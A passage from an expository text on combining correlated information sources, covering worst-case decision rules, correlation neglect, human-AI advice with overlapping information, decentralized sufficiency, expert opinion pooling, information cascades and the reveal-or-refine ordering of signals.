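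If the agency treats everyone who coughs, its expected payoff per patient is ½(0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) = 8.5, however the two symptoms are correlated. Treating everyone without a fever guarantees 6.5. A rule that uses both symptoms could do better under some correlations, but no rule can guarantee more than 8.5, for the reason shown in the table.

| Symptoms | Covid, if independent | Flu, if independent | Covid, least helpful case | Flu, least helpful case |
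|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cough and fever | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Cough only | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Fever only | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Both versions agree with the two studies. In the least helpful case, even an agency that knew the whole table would treat only the people with a cough, and would get 8.5. Since this case might be true, no rule can guarantee more than 8.5, and the cough rule guarantees that much.

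De Oliveira and colleagues prove that this holds for every problem with two states and two actions. We can describe a rule by two numbers, the probability of treating a Covid patient and the probability of treating a flu patient. The pairs possible with each source alone form a polygon. With two states, the sources can always be correlated so that together they allow only the pairs in the smallest convex shape containing all the polygons. The expected payoff is linear in the two numbers, so it is highest at a corner of this shape. Every corner belongs to one of the polygons, so a single source is enough to reach it.

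More actions can make it worth using more sources. Suppose the agency can also give a flu treatment, with a payoff of 30 for a flu patient and −20 for a Covid patient, and that its total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from the two treatments. Basing both decisions on the same symptom guarantees 8.5 + 6.5 = 15. Basing the Covid treatment on the cough and the flu treatment on the fever guarantees 8.5 + 8.5 = 17, which is the best possible guarantee.

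With two states, any choice can be split up like this. For example, the agency might choose among a conservative treatment worth 0 in both states, an intermediate one worth 30 in Covid and −20 in flu, and an aggressive one worth 50 in Covid and −50 in flu. The cough is the better guide to the step from conservative to intermediate, which changes the payoffs by 30 in Covid and −20 in flu. The fever is the better guide to the step from intermediate to aggressive, which changes them by 20 and −30. The agency should therefore choose the aggressive treatment for patients with a cough and no fever, the conservative one for those with a fever and no cough, and the intermediate one for everyone else. This guarantees 12, whereas either symptom alone guarantees 10. With n actions, n − 1 sources are always enough. A source that is fairly good at every step but best at none adds nothing to the guarantee.

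These results require two states. With three or more, even a choice between two actions may call for several sources. If the correlation within some groups of sources is known, and no source belongs to two groups, the agency can treat each group as a single source. But knowing that a common origin is the only reason sources are correlated doesn't help, since a common origin can produce any correlation.

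### Is the worst case the right standard?

The worst-case standard assumes that the agency knows each symptom's frequencies exactly but cannot rule out any correlation that fits them. It judges each rule as if an opponent chose the correlation after seeing the rule but before any patient arrives. De Oliveira and colleagues consider this suitable for a guideline an organisation must fix in advance for a whole population, when worst-case performance is the main concern.

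A Bayesian would object that the least helpful correlation is only one of many. Someone with a prior over the possible correlations can average the joint probabilities and then act as if the average were the true table. In the example, the share of Covid patients with a fever and no cough could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1, and the corresponding share of flu patients could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.5. If every value in each range is equally likely, the averages are 0.05 and 0.45, and the averaged table is the same as the one for independent symptoms. The best rule is then to treat everyone except patients with a fever and no cough. Its expected payoff is 8.75, so under this prior, getting the guarantee means giving up 0.25 per patient. But depending on the correlation, the Bayesian's rule could yield anything from 7.5 to 10.

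The worst-case standard can also lead to actions that nobody should take. The rule for two treatments gives neither treatment to a patient with neither symptom, although giving both would be better by 10 whichever disease the patient has. The standard does not penalize this because no patient lacks both symptoms in the least helpful case. The agency can fix the rule without weakening the guarantee, but it needs some other principle to justify the change.

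The Bayesian, by contrast, needs a prior for the correlation. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, tested ways of asking people for such judgements. Asking for a correlation directly gave less variable answers than working it out from other judgements. Experience and training improved the results somewhat, as did averaging one person's answers from several methods. A crude estimate may be enough to rule out extremes. In the example, the agency could check whether any patients had neither symptom.

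### Treating old information as new

In practice, people often ignore correlation even when they know where it comes from. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked students at the University of Bonn to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container, and paid them for accuracy. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent, unbiased estimate. One group of students saw all four. The other saw A's estimate and the averages of A and B, A and C, and A and D. This second group knew how the averages were made, and could take part only after correctly answering control questions about this.

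In one task the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. These four numbers contain all the information in the originals, since doubling an average and subtracting A's estimate recovers the other computer's. The right answer for both groups is therefore the average of the originals, 7.75. In terms of the numbers that the second group saw, it is

½(10.5 + 11 + 6) − ½ × 12 = 7.75.

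A's estimate has a negative weight because the other three numbers already include it. A student who averages the four messages gets 9.88. This answer is also right on average over many tasks, but it gives A's estimate a weight of 0.625 instead of 0.25. Its error variance is the same as that of averaging only 2.3 independent estimates, although the messages contain four.

The second group's answers differed significantly from the first group's in nine of the ten tasks, always in the direction of neglect. In the task above, the median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. In the task with the largest numbers, the right answer was 38,910.5 and full neglect gave 25,625. The median was 38,885.5 in the first group and 30,277 in the second. Students who saw the averages earned about €2.70 less, almost half of what students typically earned for accuracy.

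Enke and Zimmermann measured neglect on a scale where 0 is the right answer and 1 is the plain average of the messages. The median student scored 0.05 with independent estimates and 0.68 with the averages. Tripling the payments made students spend more time on the tasks, but the median with the averages was still 0.65. The scores clustered around 0 and 1, which suggests that people either saw the problem or missed it almost completely. Students with better school grades and IQ test scores showed less neglect.

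Further treatments tested whether the arithmetic was the obstacle. With only two computers and one average, the neglect disappeared, but this was an easy test because the average was the right answer. When students received the same two computers' estimates through four messages, neglect returned, even though one message was still the right answer. Another group faced the original problem with four computers, but its instructions described both the independent and the correlated set-up, and its tasks switched between them. Its median score was 0.02. The students could evidently do the arithmetic once they noticed it was needed. Enke and Zimmermann caution that they studied only one, fairly simple, kind of correlation, but they also found signs of neglect when people read real newspaper reports of overlapping economic forecasts. In a trading experiment that gave feedback after every round,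 the median score was still 0.69.

The loss from ignoring correlation depends on the decision and on which signals overlap. Suppose the shop's ten surveys have a correlation of 0.5 and the rival product would earn 0.5 for certain. The average of the ten is still sufficient, but a shop that assumes independence treats it as equivalent to ten independent surveys instead of 1.8. It then stocks the new product too readily and gains 0.126 from the surveys, instead of the 0.131 it would gain by accounting for the correlation. This is still more than the 0.100 it would gain from one survey.

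### When an extra signal makes decisions worse

Neglect can also make an informative signal harmful. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, study a person, such as a doctor, who has some information about a quantity and receives advice from an AI system. In their model, the world contains many small, independent cues. The person's estimate H is the average of the cues that the person has seen, and the AI's estimate A is the average of those it has processed. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. The AI's estimate then splits into an old part and a new part,

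A = λH + (1 − λ)Ã

where the error of Ã is independent of the error of H. The overlap is the same quantity as b in the rule for the precision that a new source adds. It cannot exceed 1 here, so the AI's estimate never needs a negative weight.

Someone who combines H and A correctly always gains from the advice, as Good's theorem requires. Amin and colleagues ask what happens to someone who knows how precise each estimate is but treats their errors as independent. Let τ0, τH and τA be the precisions of the prior, the person's estimate and the AI's estimate, and let T be their sum. The person's mean squared error is

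1/T + 2λτA/T².

The first term is what the error would be if the estimates were independent, and the second is the error added by the overlap. When the AI's estimate is very imprecise, adding it reduces the first term by about τA/(τ0 + τH)² and raises the second by 2λ times as much. Such imprecise advice therefore reduces the total error if the overlap is below one half and increases it if the overlap is above one half. When the overlap is above one half, the advice helps only if τA is greater than (τ0 + τH)(2λ − 1).

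The table shows the mean squared errors when the prior and the person's estimate both have precision 1 and the overlap is 0.6.

| Precision of the AI's estimate | Person alone | Both, combined correctly | Both, treated as independent | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.492 | 0.504 | 0.833 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.397 | 0.433 | 0.400 |

In the first row, the person would do better without the advice. In the second, the person with the advice does better than either the person or the AI alone, despite the neglect. In the last row, the AI's estimate alone is better than the person's combination of the two, though combining them correctly would be slightly better still. If the overlap were above 0.75, the neglectful person with advice would never do better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

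These results are theoretical, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real settings to future work. They cite an experiment in which radiologists' diagnoses became worse in some cases when they could see an AI's predictions. They suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss, so that the advice overlaps less with what people know. In their model, an adviser who knew H could go further and report Ã and its precision instead of A. The person could then correctly treat the advice as independent.

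## Can each source summarise its own evidence first?

In most of the examples so far, one person had all the signals and chose how much of them to keep. Often nobody has them all. For example, two hospitals may test the same drug, and each may send a health agency a number instead of its case files. Each hospital can choose a number that keeps all the evidence in its own files, but the two numbers together may still lose evidence that the combined files contain.

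Let X1 be all of one source's signals and X2 all of the other's. A summary T1 is locally sufficient if it is sufficient for X1 alone, and likewise for T2 and X2. The pair (T1, T2) is jointly sufficient if someone with both summaries loses nothing compared with someone who has both X1 and X2.

### Sources with unrelated evidence

If the two sources are conditionally independent, local sufficiency implies joint sufficiency. By the factorisation theorem, each source's likelihood has the form g · h, and the joint likelihood is the product of the two likelihoods:

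p(x1, x2 | θ) = p(x1 | θ) · p(x2 | θ) = [g1(T1(x1), θ) · g2(T2(x2), θ)] · h1(x1) · h2(x2).

The bracket depends on the signals only through T1 and T2, so the pair is jointly sufficient. The same proof works for any number of sources. Two hospitals can each summarise their results without knowing what the other is doing. If one reports 12 cures among 30 patients and the other 10 among 19, and all the patients have the same chance of a cure, the agency can add up the reports and know as much about that chance as if it had read all 49 files.

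Xu, Zhu and Chen (2013), in *Decentralized Data Reduction with Quantization Constraints*, prove the converse for conditionally independent sources. Suppose (T1, T2) is jointly sufficient, and let c be some value of X2 that is possible in every state. Then

p(x1 | θ) = [g(T1(x1), T2(c), θ) / p(c | θ)] · h(x1, c)

and the bracket depends on x1 only through T1, so T1 is locally sufficient. A source therefore can't leave out more of its evidence just because another source is reporting too.

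### Sources with related evidence

Without conditional independence, the joint likelihood is p(x1 | θ) · p(x2 | x1, θ). A locally sufficient summary T1 keeps all the information about θ in the first factor. But the second factor may depend on details of x1 that T1 leaves out, because those details help to interpret x2. Xu and Chen (2012), in *The Sufficiency Principle for Decentralized Data Reduction*, point out that if one source reports only a locally sufficient summary, the two reports may not be jointly sufficient even if the other source reports all its signals.

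Overlapping samples are a common example. Zeckhauser (1971), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, considers two investigators who take 30 and 40 observations of the same quantity, with independent normal errors of variance 1. Ten observations are in both samples, but nobody knows which ten. Each investigator's average is locally sufficient, but the two averages together are only as informative as 54.5 independent observations, although the investigators have 60 different ones. The best combination weights the averages 0.4 and 0.6, in proportion to the 20 and 30 observations that only one investigator has.

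An analyst who overlooked the overlap would use weights of 30/70 and 40/70. The result would be almost as accurate, equivalent to 54.4 observations, but the analyst would treat it as equivalent to 70. If the investigators could identify the ten shared observations and report their average separately, no information would be lost. Zeckhauser doubts that people can usually do this. The examiners at a doctoral oral exam, for instance, all hear the same answers but understand different parts of them, and would find it hard and embarrassing to work out which parts they had in common.

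Related evidence can also allow the sources to report less. If X1 and X2 are the same signal, one source need not report anything. In a less obvious example from Xu and Chen, one source has n readings x and the other has n paired readings y, with each pair drawn uniformly from the region θ < y < x < θ + 1. The joint likelihood is 2ⁿ if θ lies between max(x) − 1 and min(y), and zero otherwise, so the largest x and the smallest y are jointly sufficient. But the density of a single x is 2(x − θ), so the likelihood of all the x readings is a polynomial in θ with those readings as its roots. A locally sufficient summary of the x readings must therefore keep the whole sorted list, as with Cauchy readings.

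However, leaving a source silent can lose information if messages have to be short. Suppose two sensors have the same reading and each may send only one yes or no. If one stays silent, the receiver learns which of two ranges the reading is in, but if both answer well-chosen questions, it can learn which of four. Xu and colleagues prove that this problem does not arise with conditionally independent sources, which can each reduce their evidence to a sufficient summary before shortening it further.

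### Conditioning on a common cause

When sources are related, it is often because something unknown affects them all. Let W be a hidden quantity with two properties: once W is known, the sources are independent of each other, and the state gives no further information about the signals. Now let each source choose a summary that is sufficient for W instead of θ. Then

p(x1, x2 | θ) = Σ_w p(w | θ) · p(x1 | w) · p(x2 | w) = [Σ_w p(w | θ) · g1(T1(x1), w) · g2(T2(x2), w)] · h1(x1) · h2(x2).

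The bracket again depends on the signals only through the summaries, so they are jointly sufficient for θ. This is Xu and Chen's repair.

For example, suppose two survey firms use the same faulty phone list, so that their readings share a bias Z but otherwise have independent normal errors. Each firm's total is sufficient for W = θ + Z, so the two totals are jointly sufficient for θ, even though the firms' errors are correlated. Xu and Chen apply the same reasoning to sensors that detect a radio transmission. Under their model of how the signal fades, the sensors' readings are independent once the strength of the transmission is known, and each sensor needs to report only the strength of the signal it received.

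The repair requires a useful choice of W. The complete set of signals always has both properties, but with that choice no source could leave anything out. For Zeckhauser's investigators, W has to include the ten shared observations as well as θ, so their plain averages are not sufficient for W.

### Experts who report probabilities

An expert's posterior is a locally sufficient summary for anyone who knows the prior it started from. Suppose two experts both start from a probability of 0.5 and both report 0.8. Each expert's evidence has multiplied the odds by 4, from 1:1 to 4:1. If their evidence is conditionally independent, the combined odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. If both relied on the same study, the second report adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.8. The reports are the same in both cases, so a listener who has nothing else can't tell which probability is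 right.

Dietrich (2004), in *Opinion pooling under asymmetric information*, gives a general rule. Suppose that each of n people has some private evidence, that these pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, and that everything else they know is shared by all. If Oᵢ are the odds that person i reports and S are the odds based on the shared information alone, including the prior, then the odds based on everything are

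O1 · O2 · ... · Oₙ / Sⁿ⁻¹.

Each person's odds include the shared information, so multiplying the odds counts it n times, and the division removes the n − 1 extra counts. The table applies the rule to two experts who both report 0.8.

| Probability based on what both experts know | Probability based on everything |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 0.667 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 0.94 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the shared evidence favours the hypothesis by 16 to 1, and each expert also has private evidence against it of 4 to 1. Each therefore reports odds of 4 to 1 in favour. Neither knows that the other also has evidence against it, and together the two private pieces exactly cancel the shared evidence.

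Dietrich therefore proposes that everyone submit two probabilities, one based on the shared information and one based on all they know. For example, every juror has read the charge, so the jury can discuss it openly and agree on what it implies. A juror who noticed the defendant smile doesn't need to describe the smile, because the difference between that juror's two probabilities reflects its effect. Dietrich's simple rule does not work if some jurors share information that the others lack, and he gives a longer procedure for that case.

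Knowing exactly how much evidence the experts share may not be enough either. Suppose each expert has seen two yes-or-no signals, each right with probability 2/3, and one of the signals is the same for both. If both experts report 0.5, each has seen one positive and one negative signal. If the shared signal was positive and both private ones were negative, the three signals together imply a probability of 1/3. If it was the other way round, they imply 2/3. Someone who has only the reports can't distinguish these cases, so their estimate stays at 0.5.

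Clemen (1987), in a paper also titled *Combining Overlapping Information*, analyses how a decision maker can use experts who share information, for both normally distributed and yes-or-no evidence. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* models partly overlapping information to work out how far to "extremize" the average of several forecasts, that is, push it towards 0 or 1. The right amount depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Five people who each start at 0.5 and report 0.7 justify a probability of 0.986 if their evidence is independent, but only 0.7 if it is identical.

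### Can experts settle it by talking?

A listener may learn more by letting the experts respond to each other. If both report 0.8 and know that their evidence is independent, both will move to 0.94 after hearing each other's reports. If they know that they read the same study, both will stay at 0.8. The listener can then tell from the second reports whether the evidence was independent.

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proves that two people with the same prior and finitely many possible pieces of evidence always end up agreeing if they keep exchanging probabilities and updating. But they may not agree on the probability that their pooled evidence warrants. For example, if each person sees one of two fair coins and the question is whether the coins match, both will keep saying 0.5, although together they know the answer. Such failures are rare in the sense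 that if we pick the model's probabilities at random, one exchange almost surely gives the pooled answer. This is because different evidence then almost always leads to different probabilities, so an exact number such as 0.8137 identifies the evidence behind it. However, the listener must know which evidence would lead to which number, and an expert who rounds to 0.8 removes the information needed to identify the evidence.

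A temporary agreement can also be misleading. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) constructs one example using a step that we can write as a table of 80 equally likely cases. Two experts, one who knows the row and one who knows the column, discuss whether a claim is true.

| | Column A | Column B | Column C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 9 true, 3 false | none | 24 false |
| Row 2 | none | 3 true | 9 false |
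| Row 3 | 24 false | 8 true | none |

Suppose the actual case is in row 1 and column A. The row expert says 1/4, as he would in any row, and the column expert also says 1/4. They agree, but her answer still tells him something new. She would have said 1 in column B and 0 in column C, so he now knows that the column is A. He changes his answer to 9/12, or 3/4, and she then agrees with him. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis extend the example so that the experts say 1/4 four times in all before moving to 3/4. They prove that any finite series of opinions could come from two rational people, as long as nobody contradicts a person who claims to be certain.

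### Nine analysts and a public signal

Financial analysts who forecast a company's earnings θ have a similar problem. Suppose nine analysts share a public signal y, such as a statement by the company, and analyst i also has a private signal zᵢ. All ten signals have independent normal errors of variance 1, and the prior is so spread out that it hardly matters. Analyst i forecasts (y + zᵢ)/2, which is the best estimate from those two signals and is locally sufficient.

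The mean of the nine forecasts is half the public signal plus half the average of the private signals. Its error variance is ¼(1 + 1/9) = 0.278, whereas the average of the ten raw signals has an error variance of 0.1. The public signal enters the mean nine times, once through each analyst, so it gets a weight of 1/2 instead of 1/10.

| What the reader has | Error variance of the best estimate | Equivalent number of signals |
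|---|---|---|
| One forecast | 0.5 | 2 |
| The mean forecast | 0.278 | 3.6 |
| All nine forecasts separately | 0.278 | 3.6 |
| The mean forecast and the public signal | 0.1 | 10 |

Seeing the nine forecasts separately does not help, because their plain average is sufficient when the signals are equally good and equally correlated. Adding more analysts would hardly help either, because the public signal's error keeps the error variance of the mean forecast from falling below 0.25. With enough analysts, the raw signals would reveal θ.

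Readers lose no information about θ if the public signal y is published beside the mean forecast m. They can double m and subtract y to recover the average of the private signals, then give all ten signals equal weight, which yields 1.8m − 0.8y. Xu and Chen's theorem explains why this works. The analysts' evidence shares the error in y, so it is independent given θ and y together but not given θ alone. We can therefore take the pair (θ, y) as the hidden cause W. A forecast alone is not sufficient for W, because it doesn't separate y from zᵢ, but a forecast accompanied by y is.

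Kim, Lim and Shaw (2001), in *The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast as a Summary Forecast*, propose a correction for readers who don't have the public signal. They show that the mean forecast plus some positive multiple of its latest change is more precise than the mean forecast alone. In our example, suppose the analysts first had only the public signal and all forecast y, and then revised their forecasts when their private signals arrived. The change in the mean is m − y, and since

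1.8m − 0.8y = m + 0.8(m − y)

the right multiple is 0.8. If the public signal was 2 and the mean forecast then rose to 2.5, the private signals must have averaged 3, and the best estimate is 2.9. In this case the correction recovers everything, because the old mean forecast is the public signal. If the old forecasts already contained private information, it may recover only part of the loss.

As with surveys that share a bias, a reader can learn little about the size of the problem from agreement among the analysts. With nine analysts, the spread of the forecasts implies a standard error of about 0.17 for their mean, but the true figure is 0.53. *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment* (Barron, Kim and colleagues, 1998) shows how to estimate the precision of the public and private information by combining the spread with how far the mean forecasts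 are from actual earnings. A reader can then estimate how heavily the forecasts rely on public information in general, but not what the public signal was on a particular occasion.

### Choices as reports

People often see only what others chose, such as which product they bought. Like the analyst's verdict to the shop, a choice usually gives less detail than a probability would.

This loses information even when everyone's signals are conditionally independent. Suppose people take turns to guess the state of Tamuz's urn, in which 60 per cent of the balls have the colour that matches the state. Each person draws one ball, puts it back, and hears all the earlier guesses but doesn't see the earlier draws. Someone who finds the two states equally likely guesses the state that matches their draw. The first two guesses then reveal the first two draws. If both are "1", the odds of state 1 are 2.25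 to 1, and a red ball would reduce them only to 1.5 to 1. The third person therefore guesses 1 whatever they draw, so their guess reveals nothing about their draw. Everyone after them is in the same position. If the first two guesses differ, they cancel out and the next two people start afresh.

Two people in such a pair are both right with probability 0.36 and both wrong with probability 0.16, so the group eventually settles on the right answer only 69 per cent of the time. Economists call this an information cascade and have studied it since the early 1990s. If people could see the earlier draws, the 101st person would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

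Sato and Shimizu (2026), in *Value of Information in Social Learning*, show that giving everyone a better private signal can make matters worse. The table gives the numbers for their example. Two tests each give one of three results, and the sharp test ranks higher than the vague one in the Blackwell order.

| | Proves state 1 | Unclear | Proves state 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp test, state 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
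| Sharp test, state 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Vague test, state 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Vague test, state 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The states are equally likely. Acting gains 1 in state 1 and loses 3 in state 0, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of state 1 is above 0.75. Each person in a queue takes the test independently, sees what everyone before them did, and chooses whether to act. If the first person gets an unclear result, the probability of state 1 is 0.67 with the sharp test, so they do not act, and 0.8 with the vague test, so they do.

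| Expected gain | Sharp test, choices visible | Vague test, choices visible | Sharp test, results visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.4000 | 0.3500 | 0.4000 |
| Second person | 0.4800 | 0.4850 | 0.4850 |
| Third person | 0.4960 | 0.4985 | 0.4985 |

The first person gains from the sharp test, as Blackwell's theorem requires, but everyone later in the queue does better with the vague one. With the sharp test, people who don't act may have had either an unclear result or proof of state 0, and those behind them can't tell which. With the vague test, people decline to act only if they have proof of state 0 or have seen someone else decline. The next person can therefore tell from earlier choices whether anyone has had proof of state 0, which is all they need to know. If people could see earlier test results and not just choices, a test that ranks higher in the Blackwell order would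 never make anyone worse off.

The urn is too simple to produce this reversal. Sato and Shimizu prove that with two possible signals and two actions, apart from special cases such as exact ties, a choice reveals either the whole signal or nothing, and a better signal never hurts anyone. In general, they prove that one source is at least as good as another for everyone in the queue, whatever the decision, only if people who use the first source and see only earlier choices do at least as well as people who use the second and see all the earlier signals. Unless the second source is uninformative, the first must therefore sometimes produce, for each state, a signal that proves it. Otherwise, in some decisions, a cascade would stop the people who see only choices from learning, while those who see the signals would go on to discover the state.

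Sato and Shimizu also show that a source is at least as good as a draw from the urn for everyone if it proves the true state at least 20 per cent of the time, whichever state it is. Their argument uses a source that either proves the state or reveals nothing. People who learn nothing from it can copy the person before them, which passes any earlier proof down the queue, so the choices are as useful as the signals.

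## Does a lossless summary stay lossless when more is learned?

A summary that keeps all the evidence from several sources is lossless only relative to the signals that exist when it is made. More information often arrives after the signals are gone, and it can make the discarded detail valuable.

Suppose the state is 1 or 0 with equal chance, and two instruments each give a yes-or-no reading, where "yes" means 1. One instrument works and is right 80 per cent of the time. The other is broken and shows "yes" half the time whatever the state is. Nobody knows which one is broken, and each is equally likely to be.

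| First and second reading | Chance in state 1 | Chance in state 0 | Probability of state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| Yes, no | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| No, yes | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| No, no | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.2 |

The number of yes readings is sufficient, because the two mixed rows have the same likelihood. A person who learns either the count or both readings guesses the state correctly 80 per cent of the time when the instruments agree and 50 per cent when they disagree. The instruments agree half the time, so either way the person is right 65 per cent of the time overall.

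Now an engineer reports which instrument was broken. The person with both readings follows the working instrument and is right 80 per cent of the time, 15 percentage points more often than without the report. The person with only the count gains nothing. If the instruments agreed, it doesn't matter which one worked, and if they disagreed, this person doesn't know which one showed "yes".

### When later information is harmless

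A sufficient summary T(X) stays lossless if the later signal z is conditionally independent of the old signals X. Sufficient summaries of conditionally independent signals are jointly sufficient, and z is a sufficient summary of itself, so T(X) and z together are as informative as X and z.

The engineer's report does not meet this condition. On its own it is no evidence about the state, but it is still related to the readings once the state is known. If the state is 1, the first instrument is the working one with probability 0.8 when the readings were "yes, no" and 0.2 when they were "no, yes". The table shows how often each person guesses correctly after learning different things.

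| Later information | With the count | With both readings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 65% |
| A reading from a third instrument, known to work | 80% | 80% |
| Which instrument was broken | 65% | 80% |
| Whether the first instrument's reading was correct | 75% | 100% |

The third instrument's errors are unrelated to those of the other two, so both people gain equally from it. The information in the last row is not evidence about the state by itself, but the person with both readings can use it to learn the state exactly. *Selling supplemental information* (2025) studies supplements of this kind, which fully inform a buyer when combined with a signal the buyer already has. In one of its examples, the supplement cannot be shortened, because merging any two of its messages would leave the buyer less than fully informed.

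Which instrument works is a nuisance parameter. The count is sufficient for the state only if we average over it with even odds, and the engineer's report changes the odds. Blocker and Meng (2013), in *The potential and perils of preprocessing*, describe the same problem in scientific databases, where one team turns raw measurements into figures that other researchers use. The first team can keep a summary that is also sufficient for the nuisance parameters, which lets later researchers revise their conclusions when they learn more about the measuring process. Averaging over the nuisance parameters first leaves later researchers less work, but they inherit the first team's beliefs and may be unable to check them.

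The loss from keeping only the summary can be small. Suppose the shop assigned a variance of 4 to the second survey's unknown bias, and the agency later discloses the exact bias. The value of the two surveys then rises from 0.290 to 0.297. A shop that kept only the sufficient average can correct it for the bias but can't change the surveys' weights, so its information is worth 0.294.

A summary can also stay lossless without conditional independence. Suppose the clinic director has kept only the total of 22 cures and then hears that patient 7 was one of them. This fact is related to the case files, since it comes from them. But given the total and this fact, all the records that fit both are still equally probable at every cure rate, so the total remains lossless.

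Someone may also want to predict the later observation itself. Statisticians have a stricter standard than sufficiency for this, called adequacy. *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) defines a summary T as adequate if, once T is known, the distribution of the old signals depends on neither the state nor the later observation. Takeuchi and Akahira (1975), in *Characterizations of Prediction Sufficiency (Adequacy) in Terms of Risk Functions*, show that an adequate summary is as good as the full signals for predicting the later observation. If payoffs may also depend on the state, only adequate summaries have this property. The count is not adequate for predicting the engineer's report. Someone who must name both the state and the broken instrument succeeds 40 per cent of the time with both readings and 32.5 per cent of the time with the count.

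### When the other signal is already in hand

Sometimes the sender of a summary knows what else the receiver has. Xu and Chen analyse this with two stations in a line. The first sends a message about its signals X to the second, which has its own signals Y and makes the decision. T(X) is conditionally sufficient, given Y, if

P(X = x | T = t, Y = y, θ) is the same for every state θ.

The factorisation theorem needs only a small change, which allows g to use all of Y:

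p(x, y | θ) = g(T(x), y, θ) · h(x, y).

A summary stays lossless after a particular signal Y arrives if and only if it is conditionally sufficient given Y. In the instrument example, the count is sufficient but not conditionally sufficient given the engineer's report.

The reverse can happen too. In the example with paired readings drawn uniformly from the region θ < y < x < θ + 1, a summary of the x readings alone must keep the whole sorted list. But once we know y, x is equally likely to fall anywhere between y and θ + 1, so

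p(x | y, θ) = 1 / ∏(θ + 1 − yᵢ) if max(x) − 1 < θ, and 0 otherwise.

Only the largest x appears together with θ, so the first station can send just that number if the second station has all the y readings. Similarly, the mean forecast of the nine analysts loses no information for a reader who already has the public signal, though it loses a great deal on its own.

Xu and Chen also extend the test for the smallest summary. The first station may merge two sets of signals only if, for every value of Y, the ratio of their likelihoods is the same in every state. In the instruments example, a sender who has the engineer's report can pass on only the working instrument's reading. If only the receiver has the report, no two of the four possible pairs of readings pass the test, so the sender must transmit both readings.

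### Summaries that survive any later signal

If we don't know what will be learned later, we can't use Blackwell's theorem to determine which summaries will stay lossless. The theorem depends only on the probability of each of a signal's outcomes in each state, and these probabilities don't determine how the signal's errors are related to those of other signals.

The economists Jerry Green and Nancy Stokey gave a fuller description, which adds a random number u, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The state and u together determine every outcome. A signal divides all the pairs (θ, u) into groups, and whoever receives the signal learns which group contains the true pair. For example, let signal A be positive when u < 0.8 in state 1 and when u < 0.2 in state 0. Let signal B be positive when u ≥ 0.2 in state 1 and when u ≥ 0.8 in state 0. Blackwell's description is the same for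 both, since each is right 80 per cent of the time in either state. But in Green and Stokey's description, A and B are never wrong together, so someone who has A can learn something from B but nothing from a second copy of A.

In *Information Hierarchies*, Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2021) use this description to separate two meanings of "better informed". One person may have more accurate information than another, or may know everything the other knows. For any two signals that Blackwell's order ranks, one can construct versions in which the better signal contains the other. With more signals this may be impossible. They construct four signals, with A ranked above B and C, and both of these above D, for which no way of relating the errors lets each person know everything that those ranked below know. So if a company requires managers to see all their subordinates' information, it cannot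 use some sets of signals that Blackwell's order would allow.

Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica later asked, in *Comparisons of Signals* (2024), when one signal is at least as valuable as another, whatever the decision and whatever other signals a person has. Their answer is a condition they call reveal-or-refine, under which every outcome of the better signal either reveals the state or determines the other signal's outcome. In terms of the groups, each group of the better signal either contains only one state or lies entirely inside one group of the other signal.

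A summary remains as good as the full signals, whatever is learned later, only if the signals can be recovered from it whenever it leaves the state uncertain. The shop's first survey ranks above the second in the Blackwell order but fails this condition, because it does not show what the second found. Most sufficient summaries fail it too.

For a finite number of signals and states, the proof is short. If the condition holds, a person with T always knows either the state or X itself, and so can do as well as someone with X whatever else arrives. If it fails, some value t leaves the state open and has more than one set of signals behind it. We can then find two different sets of signals behind t, x and x′, and two different states, A and B, such that x can occur in A and x′ can occur in B. Let the later signal be an alarm that rings in just two cases:

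- the state is A and the signals were x;
- the state is B and the signals were x′.

When the alarm rings, someone with the full signals knows whether the state is A or B, but someone who knows only that T = t cannot tell. The full signals are therefore more useful than T to anyone who must say which state is true.

Few useful summaries meet this standard. The director's total of 22 cures neither proves a cure rate nor shows which patients recovered. A summary can drop detail only after the question is settled. A birdwatcher who wants to know whether all swans are white must keep every note until seeing a black one, and can then throw them all away because no later signal can change the answer.

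Lehmann's ranking is less demanding than Blackwell's because it covers only ordinary decisions. Brooks and colleagues show that it also becomes reveal-or-refine when it must hold no matter what other signals a person has.

The theorem allows for every conceivable later signal, including alarms that no one would build, so it is a poor guide to how much a summary is likely to lose. It does show that sufficiency alone doesn't guarantee that a summary will stay lossless, so anyone who relies on a summary must also assume something about which signals will arrive later.

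### Decisions over time

The order in which signals arrive matters when people can act at several points. Whitmeyer and Williams (2026) extend reveal-or-refine to this case in *Strong Dominance for Dynamic Signals*. They compare sources that deliver information period by period, assuming people forget nothing. One source is at least as valuable as another in every such problem, whatever else people learn along the way, if and only if it satisfies reveal-or-refine in every period.

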